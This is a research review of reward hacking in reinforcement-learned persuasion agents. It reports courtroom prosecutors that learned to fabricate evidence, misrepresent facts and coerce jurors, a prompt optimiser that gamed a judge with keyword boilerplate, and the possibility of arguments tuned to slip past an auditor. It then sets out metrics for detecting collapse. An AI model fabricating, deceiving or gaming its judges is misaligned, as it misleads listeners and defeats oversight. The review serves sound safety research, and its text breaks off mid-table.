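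*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* takes its cases from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. The persuader plays the prosecutor and the listener plays a juror. The prosecutor receives a description of the case and a fixed list of evidence, which the juror can't see. It then has three turns of about 500 words each to argue for a conviction. Its instructions include "Be honest about what you present." After each turn, the juror replies and reports how likely it is to convict.

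The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, for 100 steps of GRPO on 1,121 cases and kept another 100 cases for testing. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror. A neutral juror started with a belief of 0.5 and a stubborn one with a belief of 0.1. The reward for a conversation was

r = (final belief − starting belief) + 0.1 × format score

where the format score only checks that the prosecutor lays out its reasoning and argument correctly.

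Against the stubborn juror, the average belief shift on the test cases rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. The juror's belief started at 0.1, so after training it ended at about 0.96 on average, out of a possible 1. With an average that high, thin evidence can't have left the juror in serious doubt in many cases. The prosecutor had no incentive to leave any doubt, because its reward didn't depend on whether the defendant was guilty.

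To see how the prosecutor's arguments had changed, the researchers had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B read each conversation and mark which of 42 persuasion strategies it contained. They count 11 of these as misaligned. Some distort the facts, such as giving false information (a claim with no basis in the evidence list) and misrepresenting real evidence. Others pressure the juror, such as making threats, posing as an authority, and *belief coercion* (telling the juror outright what to believe).

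Training raised the average number of different misaligned strategies per game by more than 25%. The number of fabricated claims grew much faster. Against the stubborn juror, the models invented about one claim per game before training and more than six afterwards. By step 100, the 4B model used false information in nearly every game against the stubborn juror and in 73% of games against the neutral one.

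The habit carried over to two games not used in training. In one, a seller who knows the truth about five features of a house, such as whether it has a garage, tries to get a buyer to view it. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient who wants more energy, using five statements, some of them false. The 8B model's fabrications more than doubled.

The prosecutor also became pushier, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". This wording may come partly from the game's instructions, which tell the juror to update its belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, and also describe the rule to the prosecutor. A human juror would probably find the sentence odd. It is the closest thing in the study to a stock phrase, but the prosecutor still made arguments alongside it.

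The counts of misaligned strategies depend on which strategies the researchers classified as misaligned. Their 31 aligned strategies include compliments, time pressure and appeals to guilt or fear, so the counts would not have changed if training had taught the prosecutor to flatter the juror in every message. The counts also depend on the auditor, which was the same model as the juror and could miss the same things.

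### Why fabrication spread

The researchers analysed 8,800 conversations between the two persuader models and the stubborn juror to find out which strategies the juror rewarded. Some prosecutors were given the ordinary instructions, some were given definitions of all 42 strategies, and some were told to use only one strategy.

Prosecutors might use a strategy more often in cases that are easy to win, which would make a simple correlation between the strategy and the juror's final belief misleading. The researchers therefore removed the average effect of each case, and of each combination of model and instructions, from both the final beliefs and the record of strategies used. Suppose the juror usually ends one case at 0.8 and another at 0.4. After the adjustment for cases, a final belief of 0.9 counts as +0.1 in the first case and +0.5 in the second. The correlation then shows whether a strategy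 tends to appear in conversations that went better than usual for that case.

Of the 42 strategies, misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the most strongly correlated with larger shifts, and their use grew most in training. But several honest strategies, including logical argument, also correlated with larger shifts, so the prosecutor didn't have to lie to earn a higher reward.

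GRPO also compares conversations on the same case, so it would tend to reinforce these strategies. Because the models already invented claims before training, fabrication probably came up often during training and did not have to be introduced deliberately.

The correlations don't prove that fabrication caused the larger shifts. A prosecutor that writes a more forceful speech might both invent more and persuade more. But the same strategies became more common under training, which makes a causal link more likely, since GRPO reinforced them only through their association with reward.

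### Lies or mistakes

A prosecutor that invents evidence may know that the claim is false, or it may have lost track of what the evidence says. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* calls the first case deception and the second hallucination, and tests for them by asking the prosecutor about the evidence it invented.

One test case is the trial of Francis Smith for the murder of Thomas Millwood in January 1804. The evidence describes a rumour that a ghost was haunting Hammersmith and a relative's warning to Millwood about his white clothes. The agent trained as prosecutor claimed that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing, though the evidence did not establish this.

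The researchers collected 100 such claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training. They asked each version of the model whether each claim was true. In the direct test, the model saw only the case, the evidence and the claim. In the other test, the researchers put the model back in the conversation just before it had made the claim, and the court interrupted with a question it had to answer truthfully.

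The prosecutor accepted some of its fabrications as true even in the direct version, which suggests it was hallucinating. Given the same set of claims, later versions of the model accepted more of them than earlier versions did. The prosecutor therefore got worse at recognising falsehoods during training, even though the ones it invented became easier to spot.

Errors were more common when the model was back in the prosecutor role. The researchers interpret this as hallucination under pressure, but it could also be deception. A prosecutor trying to win a conviction has a reason to call its own claim true, even when the court asks for an honest answer. The direct test is less prone to this problem because the model has no case to win there. Claims that the model rejects in the direct test but still uses in court are the most likely to be lies.

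### Safeguards in the courtroom

Before any reinforcement learning, the prosecutor used fewer misaligned strategies when its instructions defined all 42 strategies and clearly banned the 11 misaligned ones. The number of misaligned strategies per game fell by 6.2% for the 4B model and 13.8% for the 8B model.

The researchers also tried training the models on good examples first. They had either the model itself or GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, argue 200 of the cases, and kept only the conversations in which the auditor found no misaligned strategy. That left 614 conversations from each source. Training on GPT-5.4-mini's examples cut the 4B model's misaligned strategies by 45.1%, but the 8B model's by only 16.4%.

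Neither measure kept working once the models were rewarded for belief shift. The models soon returned to the banned strategies, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini remained somewhat better behaved than the others at the same stage. In some cases, a model correctly listed the banned strategies in its written reasoning and then used them in its argument to the juror.

The most effective safeguard changed the reward. The auditor checked each conversation for the 11 misaligned strategies, and each one it found cost 0.3:

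r = (final belief − starting belief) + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × (number of misaligned strategies)

Suppose one prosecutor moves the juror from 0.1 to 0.9 with false information and belief coercion, and another moves it from 0.1 to 0.5 honestly. Without the format score, the original reward would be 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The penalty cuts the first reward to 0.2 and leaves the second at 0.4, so training now favours the honest prosecutor.

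The table shows the reported changes, first for the 4B model and then for the 8B model. All the models' instructions included the full list of permitted and banned strategies.

| Preparation | Misaligned strategies before reinforcement learning | Misaligned strategies after 200 steps with the penalty | Belief shift after 200 steps with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | −6.2%, −13.8% | −56.7%, −55.3% | +27.3%, +26.0% |
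| The model's own clean examples | −19.2%, −27.2% | similar to instructions only | similar to instructions only |
| GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | −45.1%, −16.4% | −72.1%, −60.5% | +31.0%, +48.5% |

The penalty limited how persuasive the prosecutor became. With the ordinary instructions and no penalty, belief shift had risen by about 76% for the 4B model and 132% for the 8B model. Still, the combination of instructions, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and the penalty gave both small models about the same balance of persuasion and honesty as GPT-5.4-mini and the larger GPT-5.5.

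Most of the improvement came from less coercion, and distortion proved harder to remove. The penalty may be partly responsible, because it applies only once per conversation to each kind of strategy. A prosecutor that has invented one claim can invent five more without further penalty. Penalizing each fabricated claim might work better, but the researchers do not report trying this.

The same auditor supplied the penalty and measured the result, so some of the drop could come from agents learning to write arguments that it fails to flag. Only a different auditor or human readers could rule that out.

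The researchers added a second training objective, in which the prosecutor models labelled statements about a case as true or false. The statements included genuine evidence, invented claims, paraphrased evidence and evidence with one detail changed, to stop the models from relying on length or style. The models became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, yet they used about as many misaligned strategies as before. The penalty, by contrast, reduced misaligned strategies without noticeably improving detection. Hallucination may explain some fabrications, but a prosecutor that can recognise a falsehood will still use it if the reward is high enough.

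### Learning to negotiate and make promises

Persuasion training doesn't always encourage fabrication. Liu and colleagues rewarded a persuader for changing the listener's probed beliefs as well as its final decision. They report that the persuader learned to work out the listener's position first and then act on it, a structure they call "diagnose-then-act". It outperformed persuaders trained only on final outcomes, and it also did well against listener models not used in its training.

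A repeated structure of this kind can be a good tactic. A traveller who always asks what the gatekeeper is worried about before answering follows a fixed pattern, but the answers will still differ between gatekeepers.

Reinforcement learning also gave small models markedly higher persuasion gains in Cheng and You's game, where the reward is the change in the listener's stance. A higher gain alone doesn't show whether a model has learned to choose better arguments, flatter the listener or make things up. The courtroom researchers found the fabrications only because they audited the messages as well as the score.

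In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play every participant in a conversation, so the persuader learns by talking to copies of itself rather than to a fixed listener. They used this method for Werewolf and for SOTOPIA, a collection of social scenarios in which two characters have private goals that often conflict. For example, a buyer and a seller may have different price limits for a car.

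A SOTOPIA conversation ends when one character achieves its goal or leaves, or after five turns each. GPT-5 then scores each character on seven criteria, including whether it achieved its goal, how believable it was and how the relationship fared, and the total becomes the reward. Training used proximal policy optimization instead of GRPO because characters in the same conversation affect each other's results, so they can't serve as a group of independent attempts.

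Rising scores would be a poor sign of progress here, because one character's gain is often the other's loss. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the trained model, Qwen2.5-7B, in 100 conversations with its untrained version. The trained model scored moderately higher on the criteria it had trained on. Its lead was larger on five finer criteria that were not part of the reward, including persuasion, empathy and promises of future cooperation, and was largest for seeking compromise.

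The gains on the new criteria are encouraging, since an agent that had only learned to satisfy the seven criteria would be less likely to improve on others. But the evaluation used GPT-5-Chat, which is closely related to the model that supplied the reward. Both models could favor agreeable, conciliatory replies, in which case the gains would partly reflect that shared bias.

In one example of successful commitment, a character who wants fried chicken promises his health-conscious friend a trip to a salad bar the next day. The scenario ends before then, so he never has to keep the promise. The courtroom auditor would count an offer that will never be delivered as a false promise, one of its 11 misaligned strategies. Here the offer earns credit as a social skill, and a judge that sees only the conversation cannot tell whether a promise is sincere.

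Jiang and colleagues identify reward hacking as a core difficulty of training in such conversations, and propose filtering individual turns for quality. Self-play alone may not remove the difficulty. The other player improves along with the persuader and might learn to resist a crude trick, but the judge never changes, so it would keep rewarding the same habits.

### Long, agreeable replies

For one experiment in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a policy to write the next line of an everyday conversation as a person would, with a judge's rating as the only reward. The policy didn't have to persuade anyone, but the experiment shows clearly what can happen when a small judge rates free-form messages.

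Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct served as both the policy and the judge. For each of about 76,000 points in a set of written dialogues, the policy produced 16 candidate replies. The judge compared each candidate with the real reply and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one point for covering all the information in it. The researchers also considered criteria for intention and style, but dropped them because the judge agreed poorly with people on those.

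Over 1,000 steps of GRPO, the average reward rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or about 1.8 when the policy could write out its reasoning before replying. Two human annotators saw no such improvement when they chose between a model's reply and the real one in blind comparisons on 100 samples. They chose the untrained model's reply 36.5% of the time and never chose a reply from either of the two policies trained on the judge's scores.

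These policies wrote long, overly accommodating replies, full of unnecessary affirmations and side details. The judge's two criteria help explain why, since a longer reply is more likely to cover everything the real speaker said and neither criterion directly penalizes extra material.

The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the real human replies, on a logarithmic scale where values nearer to zero mean higher probability. The starting model scored −3.56. Training on the judge's scores lowered this to −4.4 without written reasoning and −10.2 with it. This measure is less direct than the human comparisons, because a model could write good replies while assigning low probability to the particular wording a human used. In this case, both measures indicate that the policy had moved away from human conversation.

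For comparison, Gandhi and colleagues trained the model directly on the human replies. Its score improved to −1.72, and its replies won 47.25% of comparisons. A version that wrote out its reasoning, and received a reward when that reasoning made the real reply more probable, did slightly better, at −1.24 and 49.75%. Reasoning therefore helped the model increase whichever reward it was trained on, including a flawed one, and wasn't harmful in itself.

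This remedy requires human replies for the agent to imitate, and many persuasion games have no record of any. Where records do exist, imitating them would teach the agent to persuade as people usually do, which may not be as well as its designers want.

### A debate without much learning

Guan and Hou's results in *When Debate Fails* (2026) show that the agent that was supposed to learn barely changed, although they claim in their summary that debating agents settled into degenerate strategies that exploited weaknesses in another model.

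In one game, a *prover* defends an answer to a question about a long text by breaking it into smaller claims. An *estimator* assigns each claim a probability of being true, and the prover chooses which one to examine next. At the end, a strong model, the *oracle*, decides whether the last claim is correct. The prover is rewarded for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers. Because this reward comes from the oracle's verdicts, persuading the estimator is not enough to earn it.

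The prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero. Its KL divergence, which measures how far a policy's outputs have moved from the starting model's, remained almost flat. It would have risen a lot if the prover had collapsed onto a new strategy. The estimator did little better, with an accuracy of around 0.6 and no clear upward trend.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's theoretical incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. A simpler explanation is their set-up. The main prover had only a billion parameters and received about 20 updates, one every fifth iteration for at most 100 iterations. It often wrote sub-claims that had little to do with the original claim, and the oracle's verdicts were noisy. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters didn't clearly learn either, though the 8B run lasted only 120 iterations. The experiment shows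 that such training can fail to get started, but it is not evidence of collapse.

### Boilerplate from a prompt optimiser

The clearest case of a single repeated formula outside mathematics comes from rewriting a model's prompt rather than training its parameters. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running systems in which one model rewrites another's instructions to raise its score.

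Several of these systems checked contract clauses against company rules. The agent had to decide whether a clause broke a rule, quote the offending passage and explain the problem. A judge then passed the explanation if it matched a human reviewer's and failed it otherwise. The judge gave great weight to certain keywords, and in one case it failed a correct explanation because an expected phrase was missing.

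The optimiser exploited the same weakness by rewriting the prompt so that the agent began every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge tended to reward. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding actual defects didn't change. Wahi's compliance tests had fewer than 20 cases each, and the figures come from single runs. But repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by no more than one case, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

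A prompt applies to every answer, so one successful edit can put the same phrase in all of them at once, whereas a phrase spreads only gradually through a policy during training. The prompt optimiser's results therefore show that a judge can prefer empty boilerplate strongly enough to make it worth using everywhere, but they are weak evidence about whether GRPO would have found the same boilerplate, or how quickly.

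Wahi gives no figures for how well this judge agreed with people. The paper's agreement figures are for a different judge, which scored code quality in 54 directories from 1 to 5. That judge initially gave the same score as the reference in 25 directories (46.3%). Four rewrites of its rubric left agreement between 42.6% and 46.3%. Requiring it to write its reasons before its score then raised agreement modestly, to 28 directories (51.9%).

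This is the judge mentioned earlier that reached 80% agreement on its tuning subset. Senior engineers had scored the 15 directories in that subset, while a model calibrated on their scores had labelled the other 39. The percentages correspond to 12 matches among the 15 and 16 among the 39, or 41%. The judge may have done worse on the second group because of overfitting, the model-generated labels, or both.

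### One phrase, one tactic or a new mix

The cases differ in how far the agent's behaviour narrowed.

| Study | Source of the reward | What the agent did more | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wahi | Judge's verdict on an explanation | Wrapped every explanation in one preamble | One formula, through a rewritten prompt |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Judge's rating of a reply | Wrote long replies with needless affirmations | One style |
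| Liu and colleagues | Mainly the listener's beliefs and decision | Diagnosed, then acted | One conversational tactic |
| *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* | Listener's change of belief | Fabricated, misrepresented and urged | A new mix, with fabrication in nearly every game |
| Jiang and colleagues | Judge's rating on seven criteria | Sought compromise, showed empathy, made promises | A new mix |
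| Guan and Hou | Oracle's verdicts | Little that was new | No clear learning |

None of these studies shows a judge's rating alone driving a trained agent to a single phrase in a persuasion game. The collapse onto the single phrase "Thought Process:" happened in a task with reference answers. Wahi's case involved an empty formula and a judge, but no trained policy. The everyday conversations involved a judge and a trained policy, but the policy learned a style, and nobody was trying to persuade. The courtroom agent was trained to persuade, but its reward came from the listener's belief, and it varied its inventions from case to case.

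Several features of the courtroom game probably made it harder for training to settle on a single phrase. A 500-word speech has room for many tactics, so a successful one can become common without replacing the others. The prosecutor had to respond to the juror over three turns, and every case came with different evidence. Training also lasted only 100 steps and included a mild penalty for drifting from the starting model. A game like the one at the gate, with one short message, a fixed situation and a rubric score, would have none of these protections unless its designer added them.

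These studies report no such collapse, but this is weak evidence that it is rare, because few of them looked for it. In the courtroom, the auditor recorded whether belief coercion occurred, but not whether the prosecutor used the same sentence each time. The number of misaligned strategies per game rose, so the prosecutor was not relying on a single tactic. But the wording of each tactic could have become almost identical across cases without changing the strategy counts.

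## Measuring whether an agent's behaviour has narrowed

A count of tactics, like the one in the courtroom study, can miss repeated wording. An agent that keeps rewording a single tactic can also go undetected if the only measure is a count of repeated sentences. Detecting both kinds of narrowing takes several measures, most of which need only a batch of messages and a few lines of code.

The mean score can't replace these measures, because it can rise by the same amount whether or not behaviour has narrowed. If it rises from 3.0 to 4.5 while the traveller trains at the gate, the traveller may have learned to give each gatekeeper a better reason, or it may be sending all of them the same compliment, which the judge scores 4.5. In Zhao and colleagues' run, the judge was still accepting most replies after the policy had collapsed.

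### Identical messages

The simplest measure is the share of messages that match the most common one. If the traveller writes "A gatekeeper as wise as you already knows that this gate should open" in 240 of 256 messages, and the other 16 are all different, the share is 240/256, or 94%. This measure is easy to interpret, but it doesn't show how varied the other messages are. A share of 50% could mean that the traveller alternates between two phrases, or that half of its messages are unique.

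*Entropy* takes the whole distribution into account. If p(i) is the share of message i,

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

If 240 of 256 messages repeat one phrase and the other 16 are unique, the entropy is 0.59 bits. The repeated phrase contributes 0.09 bits and the unique messages contribute 0.50. If all 256 messages differed, the entropy would be 8 bits.

Entropy is easier to picture when converted from bits into an *effective number* of messages, 2^H. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains the same idea in ecology, where a system with an effective number of h is as diverse as one with h equally common species. The traveller's batch contains 17 different messages, but its effective number is only 2^0.59, or about 1.5, compared with 256 if every message differed. A batch of 64 could never score above 64, so the batch size has to stay the same from one check to the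 next.

All three measures fail if the wording changes slightly. If the traveller replaced "wise" with a different adjective each time, every message would be unique, the share of the most common message would fall to 0.4%, and the entropy would rise to the full 8 bits. Comparing only the first few words of each message would still reveal the repetition. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes a check for such formulaic openings because language models often produce them and readers notice them at once.

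### Repeated word sequences

An *n-gram* is a sequence of n consecutive words, and the distinct-n score is

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

The traveller's phrase has 13 words, so it has 12 word pairs. Suppose the 16 unique messages are the same length and share no word pairs with it or with each other. With 240 exact copies of the phrase, the batch has 204 different pairs out of 3,072, so distinct-2 is 0.07. Using a different adjective in each copy changes only two pairs per message and raises the score to 0.22, which is still far below 1. Exact matching would find no repetition in that second batch.

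The score also depends on length, since a longer text reuses more words. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) shows it falling almost in a straight line as replies get longer. Training often changes the length of an agent's messages, so distinct-n can move even if the agent is no more repetitive than before. The paper's corrected score divides the number of different tokens, N, by the number expected if the same total, C, came at random from a vocabulary of size V:

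adjusted distinct = N / (V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^C])

Neither version detects a paraphrase. "Anyone with your judgement can see that I belong inside" repeats the original's flattery but shares no word pair with it.

### Messages with the same meaning

To detect paraphrases, a researcher has to group messages by meaning. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) did this in *NoveltyBench* for answers to open-ended requests such as "Tell me a riddle". They treated two answers as equivalent if a user who had seen one would gain nothing from seeing the other. They labelled 1,100 pairs by hand and trained a small model on 1,000 of them to judge equivalence. Their software uses this model to compare each new answer with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. The score is the number of groups.

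In a persuasion game, it would be natural to group messages that give the listener the same reason. These groups can then replace exact messages in the entropy formula. If the 240 messages were all rewordings of one compliment and the other 16 each gave a different reason, correct grouping would again give an effective number of 1.5.

The grouping model makes mistakes, however, and they accumulate. The one in *NoveltyBench* agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 test pairs. Suppose a model wrongly matches one in five pairs of different messages, independently each time. Ten messages that all differ would then form only five or six groups on average, because each new message has several chances of a false match. A low count can therefore result from grouping errors as well as from a narrowing of the agent's behaviour.

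Other measures avoid sorting messages into groups. They use *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. *The Vendi Score* (2022) turns them into an effective number. It takes the table of similarities between all n messages, divides it by n, and calculates the entropy of the table's eigenvalues, λ:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The result is 1 if all n messages are alike and n if they are completely different. It is 1.5 for 240 exact copies and 16 unrelated messages, as before. If the 240 were rewordings with a pairwise similarity of 0.9, it would be about 3.4, while exact matching would count all 256 messages as different.

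Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 measures of this kind in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built collections of 10,000 items and varied either the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread among them, or how far apart the categories were. The most widely used measure, the average distance between pairs of items, did worse than several alternatives in all three tests. Graph Entropy, which is based on a network linking the items, did best overall. The traveller's 256 messages have mainly lost evenness, since 17 different messages remain but one dominates. However, the real texts in the comparison came from Wikipedia and differed by topic. An embedding that separates topics well might still put a letter about medicine next to a plea for medicine, although they are different tactics.

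### The same replies in every situation

A persuader may use many different messages and still ignore its listener. Suppose travellers meet four gatekeepers equally often and have four messages to choose from. One traveller picks a message at random each time. Another has a different fixed message for each gatekeeper, such as showing a letter to the strict one and pleading with the kind one. Over all their conversations, both travellers use each message a quarter of the time, so both have an entropy of 2 bits. Measured separately for each gatekeeper, the entropy is still 2 bits for the random traveller but zero for the one who adapts. Measuring only the variety within each situation would therefore wrongly suggest that the adaptive traveller's behaviour had narrowed.

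*Mutual information* distinguishes them. With X as the situation and Z as the message,

I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

where H(Z) is the entropy over all situations and H(Z | X) is the average entropy within one. The careless traveller gets 2 − 2 = 0 bits and the adaptive one 2 − 0 = 2 bits. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call it *template collapse* when an agent's reasoning stays varied within each situation but stops depending on the situation.

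Researchers can't calculate mutual information exactly for long texts, so they approximate it with a guessing test. For each piece of reasoning, the software calculates how likely the policy would have been to write it in each situation in the batch, then guesses the situation where that probability is highest. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the situation, the guesses are right no more often than chance, which is 1.6% for 64 situations. The test needs no extra model, because the policy supplies the probabilities.

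The researchers trained agents on puzzles, mathematics, web shopping and other tasks. Without countermeasures, the mutual-information score fell well before the success rate did, while entropy within situations stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, one version of the score correlated with success at +0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. That correlation is modest, so the score is more useful as a warning than as a forecast. The tests also covered the agents' private reasoning and involved no listener.

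For persuasion, the guessing test has an obvious loophole. A traveller who inserts the gatekeeper's name into the same compliment makes every message easy to match to its situation. Removing names and other copied details before the test would partly close it. A simpler check needs no access to the policy's probabilities. *Interaction Theater* (2026) compares an agent's comments from different conversations by compressing them:

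distance(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

where C is the compressed size and xy is the two texts joined together. If two messages each compress to 100 bytes and the joined text to 105, the distance is 0.05, and the agent has written nearly the same thing twice. A joined size of 200 bytes would give a distance of 1.

Checks for narrowing across situations should include conversations that the persuader usually loses. In mathematics training, *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that narrowing spread from the questions the policy had solved to those it had never solved, so that it gave fewer different answers than the starting model to both. A traveller rewarded for flattering vain gatekeepers might likewise start flattering strict ones, even though flattery has never worked on them.

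### A combined score for dialogues

Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, combined three kinds of measure into one score for conversations between agents:

CORE = [H(C) / log K] × (1 − repeated share)^α × (1 − average similarity)^β

H(C) is the entropy over clusters of similar content, and K is the maximum number of clusters. The repeated share is the proportion of n-grams that occur more than once, and the average similarity is measured between the embeddings of consecutive utterances. The exponent α describes how unevenly the dialogues use words, and β describes how fast their vocabulary grows. With a normalised entropy of 0.8, a repeated share of 0.3, an average similarity of 0.5, α = 2 and β = 0.6, the score is 0.8 × 0.49 × 0.66, or about 0.26.

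They paired eight open models in every combination and had each pair hold 30 ten-turn dialogues under each of three prompts, for 5,760 dialogues in all. The competitive prompt told the models to outwit an opponent in a negotiation, the cooperative one to solve a puzzle together, and the neutral one to chat. Neutral dialogues had the highest average (0.247), followed by cooperative (0.163) and competitive ones (0.155).

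Having a goal therefore seems to narrow a conversation, as expected, since a negotiation about price has to keep returning to the price. The gap between the competitive and cooperative averages is tiny next to the standard deviation of about 0.16 within each condition. Pandey and colleagues describe competitive vocabularies as more constrained, but they counted slightly more distinct words in competitive dialogues (1,163 on average) than in cooperative ones (1,059). The choice of model mattered far more than whether the dialogue was competitive or cooperative. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the scores ranged from 0.02 for Gemma-7B to 0.39 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The study involved no training, so it measures the models' existing behaviour, not the effect of a reward.

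CORE has drawbacks as a monitor for a persuader in training. It combines both speakers' messages, so a repetitive listener lowers the persuader's score. If researchers calculate it one dialogue at a time, they will miss a persuader that gives the same varied speech in every conversation. Because the score is a product of three parts, a fall doesn't show which part changed. Logging the parts separately, for the persuader's messages alone, would avoid most of these problems.

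### Signals from the training run

Training software already records several quantities that can reveal narrowing, including message length. Length dropped sharply in Zhao and colleagues' run, but it rose for the policies that Gandhi and colleagues trained to write everyday dialogue. The spread of lengths is also worth recording, because an agent that repeats one phrase produces messages of almost constant length.

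Another is the KL divergence from the starting policy, which surged in Zhao and colleagues' run. If a phrase goes from 1% of messages to 95%, the divergence must be at least

0.95 × ln(0.95/0.01) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.99) ≈ 4.2

The divergence also rises when an agent learns something useful, so its size alone doesn't separate learning from collapse. It can also fall again after a collapse, so a low final value doesn't rule one out. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes a small model trained to write summaries of about 20 characters. The model instead filled every answer with random numbers up to the maximum length. All eight answers in each group then had the same length and the same poor score, so every advantage was zero. Only the penalty for diverging from the starting model still affected training, and the divergence fell back to about 0.05 while the answers remained useless.

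The third quantity is how much rewards vary within each group. If a judge has a 95% chance of accepting each answer, independently of the others, it would accept all eight answers in about 66% of groups (0.95⁸), and those groups would provide no training signal. At an acceptance rate of 50%, all eight answers would get the same verdict in fewer than one group in a hundred. When the answers are near-copies of each other, their verdicts are not independent, and even more groups provide no signal.

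A rise in the number of such groups is ambiguous. In *RAGEN-2* it accompanied improvement, because the policy succeeded on every attempt at more of its tasks. But low variance may also cause narrowing. When rewards barely differ, the penalties built into training make up most of each update, and they push in the same direction whatever the situation. *RAGEN-2* tested this by training separate agents on a box-pushing puzzle, each with only a quarter of the prompts. The agent trained where rewards varied most solved 21.1% of puzzles and had a mutual-information score of 0.95, compared with 11.0% and 0.73 for the agent trained where they varied least.

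### The Echo Trap

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked these signals through training runs that collapsed. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on four tasks: choosing between two gambles (Bandit), solving a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban), crossing a slippery frozen lake, and shopping online. On the gambles, the agent reasoned about its options in varied ways early in training, but later repeated the same phrasing each time. They call this the *Echo Trap*. Training reinforces a line of reasoning that happened to earn rewards, and the agent then learns from more and more copies of it.

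Online shopping improved without collapsing. The table shows when the signals changed in the other three tasks, using proximal policy optimization.

| Task | Spread of rewards | Mean reward | Gradient spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | Dropped sharply at step 40 | Collapsed at step 90 | Step 90 |
| Bandit | Lowest around step 70 | Peaked at step 120 | Step 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapsed near step 10 | Collapsed near step 10 | Step 110 |

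Agents were unlikely to recover after a spike in the size of the gradient, which is the change to the model's parameters computed at each update. The spread of rewards gave about 50 steps' warning of collapse in two tasks and none in the third. Entropy declined steadily in healthy runs and often jumped or swung erratically in collapsing ones.

The rules of the tasks determined these rewards, so an agent that got worse eventually scored worse. A persuader that exploits a judge with a particular phrase may never score worse, because the judge keeps rewarding that phrase. Its mean reward would stay high and flat, which would look like success, although the spread of rewards could still shrink as it uses the phrase more often.

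### A monitoring routine

A practical routine starts with a fixed set of situations that the agent never trains on. If the agent writes eight messages for each of 32 situations, every check yields 256 messages. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the agent's word choices are, must also stay fixed, because lowering it makes any model more repetitive.

| How often | What to record |
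|---|---|
| Every step | Mean reward, its spread within groups, share of groups with identical rewards, message length and its spread, KL divergence, gradient size |
| Every 10 steps | Share of the most common message and opening, effective number of messages, adjusted distinct-2, compression distance between situations |
| Every 25 steps | Groups by meaning, the guessing test, and 20 randomly chosen messages for a person to read |

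The interval between readings should be shorter than the time a phrase takes to become dominant. In the idealised calculation earlier, a phrase went from 18% of messages to 82% in 50 steps, so someone reading every 25 steps would see it at least once between those two points. Reading 20 messages each time is enough, because if a phrase appears in 18% of messages, the chance that at least two of the 20 contain it is about 90%. A faster learning rate would require more frequent reading.

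The reader should also look at a few messages from the largest group and at the highest-scoring messages, which show what training is about to reinforce, possibly before it has become common. Reading can also catch a failure that diversity measures miss, because a batch of fluent wrong solutions, like those in Wang's study of judge hacking, could be as varied as a batch of correct ones.

No universal threshold separates healthy variety from collapse. In *NoveltyBench*, ten answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell into 1.8 groups on average, while ten from the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B fell into 6.7, although neither model was trained against a persuasion judge. Scores also depend on the task. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the same base model had an adjusted distinct score of 0.68 on one set of instructions and 1.16 on story writing.

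Thresholds for narrowing should come from an early checkpoint of the same agent in the same game. The untrained model is a worse baseline because the first few updates often change the length and layout of its outputs harmlessly as the agent learns the game's format. Five batches from the early checkpoint would give a mean and standard deviation for each measure. For instance, if the effective number of tactics averaged 12 with a standard deviation of 1, two consecutive checks below 9 would justify pausing the run.

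An early checkpoint's behaviour may already have begun to narrow, as the Sokoban agent's had by step 10. Someone should read the checkpoint's messages before using it as the baseline, and keep the untrained model's figures for comparison.

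## Finding out whether the judge is the cause

Suppose monitoring shows that the traveller now sends nearly every gatekeeper the same compliment. The judge may overrate compliments, or a compliment may be the best thing to say at this gate. If the traveller trains against a copy of itself, the two players may have settled into a routine. A bug may also be hiding each gatekeeper's orders from the traveller, leaving it nothing to adapt to. Replacing the judge would help only if the judge is the cause.

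### Four tests

The tests below compare messages from an early checkpoint with messages written later in training, after the behaviour narrowed. One test uses a *held-out judge*, which checks results but never supplies the training reward.

| Test | Judge's error | Best tactic | Self-play routine | Fault in data or code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore early and late messages with a held-out judge | Gain shrinks, unless both judges share the error | Gain remains | Little gain under either judge | Gain may shrink |
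| Have people compare early and late messages blind | No preference for late ones | Preference for late ones | No clear preference | No clear preference |
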